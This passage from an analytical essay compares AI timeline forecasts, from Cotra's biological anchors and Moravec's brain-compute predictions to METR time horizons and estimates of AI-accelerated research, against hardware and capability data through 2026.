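Alexander thought the choice of anchor had turned out not to matter much. This is largely true of the average, since the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and keeping only the medium-horizon one would hardly change Cotra's median. But the cancellation depends on the weights she chose. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by seven orders of magnitude, or nearly 13 years of growth at 3.6 times a year. That is more than the ten years saved by replacing 3.6 with 10.7.

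In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, pointed out a related weakness. Cotra's model was too confident because it used a wide probability distribution for the requirement but single values for core growth terms such as algorithmic efficiency. It gave only about a 10% chance of a date by 2031, even though a plausible change to one growth rate could bring the median close to that year.

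The growth since 2020 can test an anchor only once training runs have reached the amount of computation it specifies. If the largest runs grew by a factor of 10.7 a year from 10^23 FLOP, they would reach about 5 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2026, measured in 2020 algorithms. They would have passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 in about 2025. The economy has not started to grow ten times as fast, which is some evidence against that anchor, though Cotra had allowed that transformative AI might take much more computation. The largest runs are not yet close to any of the other medians.

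Alexander nevertheless considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out. He cites measurements by METR, which times people on various tasks and finds the longest ones that AI can complete. By February 2026 the best systems had progressed from tasks of a few seconds to several hours, and were approaching a day, without yet transforming the economy. But task length is different from Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience that passes before a trainer can tell whether a change helped. She had suggested that a model trained on short problems might learn to handle long ones. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, where feedback is immediate, so success at tasks lasting hours counts slightly in favour of short horizons. If training compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, training runs will reach the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP in about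 2028.

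## The forecasts of 1988 and 1998 compared with the machines of 2026

Moravec's forecasts are easier to score than Cotra's because he named a speed and a price. In *Mind Children* he expected a $1,000 personal computer to perform 10^13 operations per second by 2030. Nvidia began selling a graphics card for games that reached that speed, the $699 GTX 1080 Ti, in March 2017, thirteen years early. By then $1,000 in 1988 money was worth about $2,000, enough to buy the rest of the computer as well.

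The 1998 forecast asked for ten times the speed, 100 million MIPS, in home computers before 2030. This one is a closer call.

### What $1,000 of 1998 money buys

American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's budget comes to about $2,000 in 2026. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 graphics card at $1,999. It performs 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so it reached Moravec's target speed for about the budget he set, though the price doesn't include the computer the card needs. Compared with the 500 MIPS of 1998, this is a doubling about every 18 months, the middle of the three rates on his price curve.

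The card's price had risen to $5,090 by September 2026, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), its update for the last quarter of the year, found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. At $5,090 a card, Moravec's budget buys two fifths of one, or about 4 × 10^13 operations per second. His forecast was right at launch-day prices but falls short by a factor of about 2.5 at September 2026 prices, with three years left to run.

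The comparison assumes that an operation on a graphics card is equivalent to one of Moravec's instructions, such as adding two ten-digit numbers. An ordinary processor can carry out such instructions in any order and choose each one based on the result of the last. A graphics card gets its speed by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, and a program whose steps depend on one another leaves most of the card idle.

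Graphics cards are faster still when the numbers are short. A ten-digit number needs 34 bits, but the cards can also work with four-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3.4 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second, a figure that assumes half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip.

| Hardware and task | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| 16-core desktop processor, general instructions | 3 × 10^11 |
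| RTX 5090, writing text for one user with a language model | 4 × 10^12 |
| RTX 5090, 32-bit arithmetic | 10^14 |
| RTX 5090, four-bit arithmetic, as advertised | 3.4 × 10^15 |

The first row assumes 5 billion cycles per second and four instructions per cycle. The figure in the second row is low because the card must read every parameter from memory for each piece of text it produces. It can read 1.8 × 10^12 bytes per second. With one byte per parameter and two operations on each, that allows only 3.6 × 10^12 operations per second, so the card's processors are idle most of the time.

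The 32-bit row is a fair match for the retina, because graphics chips are good at repeating a few steps at every point of a picture, which is how edges are found. Nobody knows which row suits the rest of the brain. If the first row does, Moravec's forecast is wrong by a factor of 300, because ordinary processors have improved far more slowly than he expected. Short numbers may also be a fair basis for comparison, because von Neumann thought nerve signals carried only two or three decimal places, which is seven to ten bits.

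### A hundred terabytes

Moravec also wanted 100 million megabytes of memory, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about one three-thousandth of that. It can read all of its memory in 18 milliseconds, while a machine built to his rule of one megabyte per MIPS would take about a second. Moravec had described machines like this as fast but "unnecessarily limited to small programs".

In mid-2025, before a shortage drove prices up, ordinary memory chips cost about $3 per gigabyte. A hundred terabytes would have cost $300,000, or 150 times his $2,000 budget. Hard disks were much cheaper, at $15 to $20 per terabyte, so the budget would just have covered five 20-terabyte disks. But reading all five in full takes about 22 hours, even in parallel, so a machine that had to search its whole memory this way would be too slow to seem intelligent.

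So the memory forecast was about 100 times too high, unless slow storage counts. How much this matters depends on whether Moravec was right to guess that each synapse holds one byte. Kimi K2, a Chinese language model of 2025, has a trillion parameters, which take up one terabyte at one byte each. Models of that size store more facts than any person knows, so 100 terabytes looks like more than a machine needs to match human recall.

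### October 2005

Moravec thought the largest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough by about 2008, and he was right about the hardware. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, and IBM's Roadrunner reached 10^15 in 2008.

In October 2005, Blue Gene/L had 2.8 times Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power. The leading achievement in robotics that month was several driverless cars crossing 132 miles of desert. Two years later, other driverless cars drove in urban traffic for half a day. Computers could take dictation and translate roughly, but no program could hold a sensible conversation.

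Moravec had predicted that nobody would use such machines to build an artificial person, so this doesn't contradict him. But his figure for computing power leaves out the computation needed for training. Even if somebody in 2005 had known exactly how to build GPT-3, training it would have taken about 3 × 10^23 operations, or about 35 years on Blue Gene/L at full speed, and GPT-3 was far from human-level.

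### Data centres instead of robots

Moravec ruled out supercomputers, so his forecast relied on commercial robots to pay for progress. In the version of *Rise of the Robots* that *Scientific American* printed in 2008, he described four generations of robots, each earning the money for the next.

| Generation | MIPS | Comparable animal | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | Lizard | Almost any simple chore, exactly as programmed |
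| Second | 100,000 | Mouse | Improve on the job through reward and punishment |
| Third | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearse tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 100 million | Human | Abstract and generalise |

Moravec knew that the robot business was doing badly. Only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide. Customers returned robots that ran faultlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. He judged that a robot had to run for six months without trouble to be worth buying. His own company, Seegrid, had sold its first dozen warehouse robots by late 2007.

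Moravec expected the first generation of robots, with the intelligence of a lizard, by 2010. The hardware was ready by then, since a few high-end desktops had 50,000 MIPS, but no robot was general enough to do almost any simple chore. In 2026 humanoid robots still work mostly in trials and on narrow jobs, although they have far more computing power than Moravec thought a lizard's intelligence required. Premise 3, that intelligence follows once the hardware is affordable, has therefore failed at the lizard stage, where the predicted intelligence is more than fifteen years late.

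Moravec described what would prove him wrong. If greater computing power does not lead to human abilities, he wrote, people will someday find skills that robots still lack when their computers can match a whole brain. By his figures, computers can now do so, and robots still lack the skill to do housework. However, he set no time limit, and he could fairly say that robot builders have had machines this powerful for only a few years. That defense does not work for the lizard, because builders have had computers that match a lizard's brain, by his figures, for longer.

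The money came from software instead. Companies trained language models on text in enormous data centres and sold access to them over the internet, so the customer's computer hardly mattered. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, assembled 100,000 H100 chips in one place, which together can perform about 10^20 operations per second, as much as a million human brains by Moravec's estimate. Data centres also avoid most of the waiting shown in the second row of the hardware table, because a chip that serves many users at once can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them.

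Moravec did foresee how the learning would work. In 1998 he pointed out that every animal has to learn for itself, while one robot's learning can be copied to another. "Big computers at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's, would process large training sets under human supervision. Engineers would then distil the results into efficient programs and copy them into great numbers of robots. Apart from the robots, that is a good description of how companies make and distribute language models. His factor of 1,000 was too low, since a model trained on 100,000 chips and run on eight uses 12,500 times as many chips in training.

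Moravec never connected this idea with his remark, in the same paper, that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine "to develop one ersatz-human". If the result can be copied 10,000 times, the $20 million comes to $2,000 per copy. His own account of training was a good reason to expect that AI would get the largest computers first, but he still based his forecast on cheap ones.

### The flooded landscape

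In the same paper, Moravec forecast the order in which computers would match human abilities. He pictured these abilities as a landscape, with height representing how good people are at something, and the advance of computers as a slow flood. The flood had covered the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memorisation half a century before, and had just reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the peaks of locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction within another fifty years. This order reflects Moravec's paradox, since the abilities that have been evolving longest are the last that computers match.

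Computers did master chess early, as Moravec's picture suggests, but theorem proving took much longer. The proof that the EQP program found in 1996 remained an isolated success for years, and general-purpose models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad only in 2025. By 2026, though, AI was proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Movement has come late, as Moravec predicted. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but robots still have trouble using their hands.

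Machines could discuss almost anything while they were still clumsy at folding laundry, whereas Moravec thought they would be able to talk intelligently on any subject only once the highest peaks were under water. The most likely reason is that people have written down trillions of words for a model to learn from but have kept no comparable record of what their hands do. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's imitation game with five-minute typed exchanges, and interrogators took GPT-4.5, told to play a character, for the human 73% of the time. These exchanges didn't test other parts of social interaction, such as reading a face or keeping a promise.

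Work that needs judgement is a second exception. The evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The poor results on test design are odd by the evolutionary argument, since designing AI evaluations is one of the most recent human activities and so should be among the easiest for machines.

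The usual explanation is based on how models are trained rather than on evolution. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which a computer checks each answer automatically, but no computer can check whether a research idea is good. Theorem proving fits both explanations because it is recent and easy to check. Evaluation design favours the training explanation because it is also recent but hard to check. The evidence is thin, since METR has few such tasks, and the results are improving. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

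### Moravec's later dates

Moravec's predicted date for human-level machines hardly changed after 1990. In 1995 he said that by around 2040 there would be "no job that people can do better than robots", according to a collection of old predictions at Elon University. The abstract of *Robot* (Moravec, 1999) gives 2040 for human-level machines and 2050 for machines that surpass people. Moravec (2003) expected robots to reach human-scale intelligence "before 2050".

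In his 2008 article, Moravec predicts that a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities will exist by 2040, and that robots will surpass people well before 2050. People sometimes cite a longer-range forecast from 2009, that computers with 100 million MIPS will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. That line appears above the text of the same article, which *Scientific American* put on the web in March 2009, and it was already there in Moravec's 1999 original.

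In 2008 Moravec moved his date for hardware to match the human brain from the 2020s to between 2028 and 2038. He had thought the power of home computers was doubling every year, but it had gone from about 500 MIPS in 1998 to 10,000 in 2008, a doubling every 28 months. He kept 2040 as the date for the intelligent robot, which left programmers less time, though he didn't say so. He may have felt that software was going well, but no robot with a lizard's intelligence had appeared yet.

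### Albanie's revival

Moravec's essays gained new readers once large language models began to work. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie, whose job is to evaluate AI systems, calls their argument the "Compute Theory of Everything" and dates it to the 1976 essay. He came to the argument after spending months at Oxford designing clever networks for computer vision. Early in 2021, a simple system beat them because its builders had used far more computation to train it.

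He highlights the 1998 paper's opening claim that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. If that is right, he argues, AI is not about to level off, because the computers due in the next few years will be far more powerful than those of 2025. He adds that betting against Moravec has been "a great way to miss the big trends".

Anyone who bet in 1976 that a million-dollar machine would not match the human brain in 1986 would have won. The trend Albanie describes is real, and vision, a field Moravec knew well, is a good example of it. But much of the hardware came from companies spending more, which Moravec did not expect. Albanie mentions the 100 million MIPS, the estimate behind the 1998 paper's title, but he argues entirely from growth, so his argument would work just as well if nobody had ever estimated what a brain computes.

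### Task lengths

Leading forecasters have made the same change, and since 2025 many have worked from METR's time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on more than a hundred tasks. This length indicates how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes much faster than the expert did.

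Albanie gives the horizon as about 5 minutes in early 2024 and 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025. Even Cotra now forecasts this way. In January 2026 she guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her guess already felt much too conservative. METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of long enough tasks.

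METR added longer tasks in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, so on this trend models would manage year-long tasks in the middle of 2028.

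A horizon has an advantage over a brain estimate because it measures what AI does, but it still needs a threshold. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, originally used horizons to predict when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. Moravec had a similar problem with his MIPS figure.

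The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the real figures were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam discusses the objection that some of the gap may come from employees asking for things that nobody could do. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when doing Epoch AI's own work.

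A factor of 33 need not be fatal to the forecasts, because it is only about five doublings. If horizons for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would run just 18 months behind. Naam's more damaging claim is that they are growing much more slowly, so the gap widens every month. His evidence covers only June to October 2026, a short time from which to judge a trend.

### The speed of AI research

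By November 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved on to evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

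Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI by itself speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. The two figures give nearly the same result, 1.72, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by then had been below 4%. They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

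This relies too heavily on one company's figures. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. The 80% figure is a guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

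An experiment would be better, and METR has tried a small one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using a model that METR assigned at random. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The experiment used a single task whose result can be timed, and models are best at tasks of that kind.

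Lifland and colleagues list six ways to forecast a date, none of which starts from the brain. These include extrapolating the research judgement of models, the speed-up that employees report, and the share of Anthropic's work that AI has taken over. Their main model still uses Cotra and Davidson's framework, in which AI reaches a milestone when effective compute passes some required amount. Cotra based that amount on neurons and genomes, while the AI Futures Project based it on time horizons and, since August 2026, has preferred to use the speed-up in coding.
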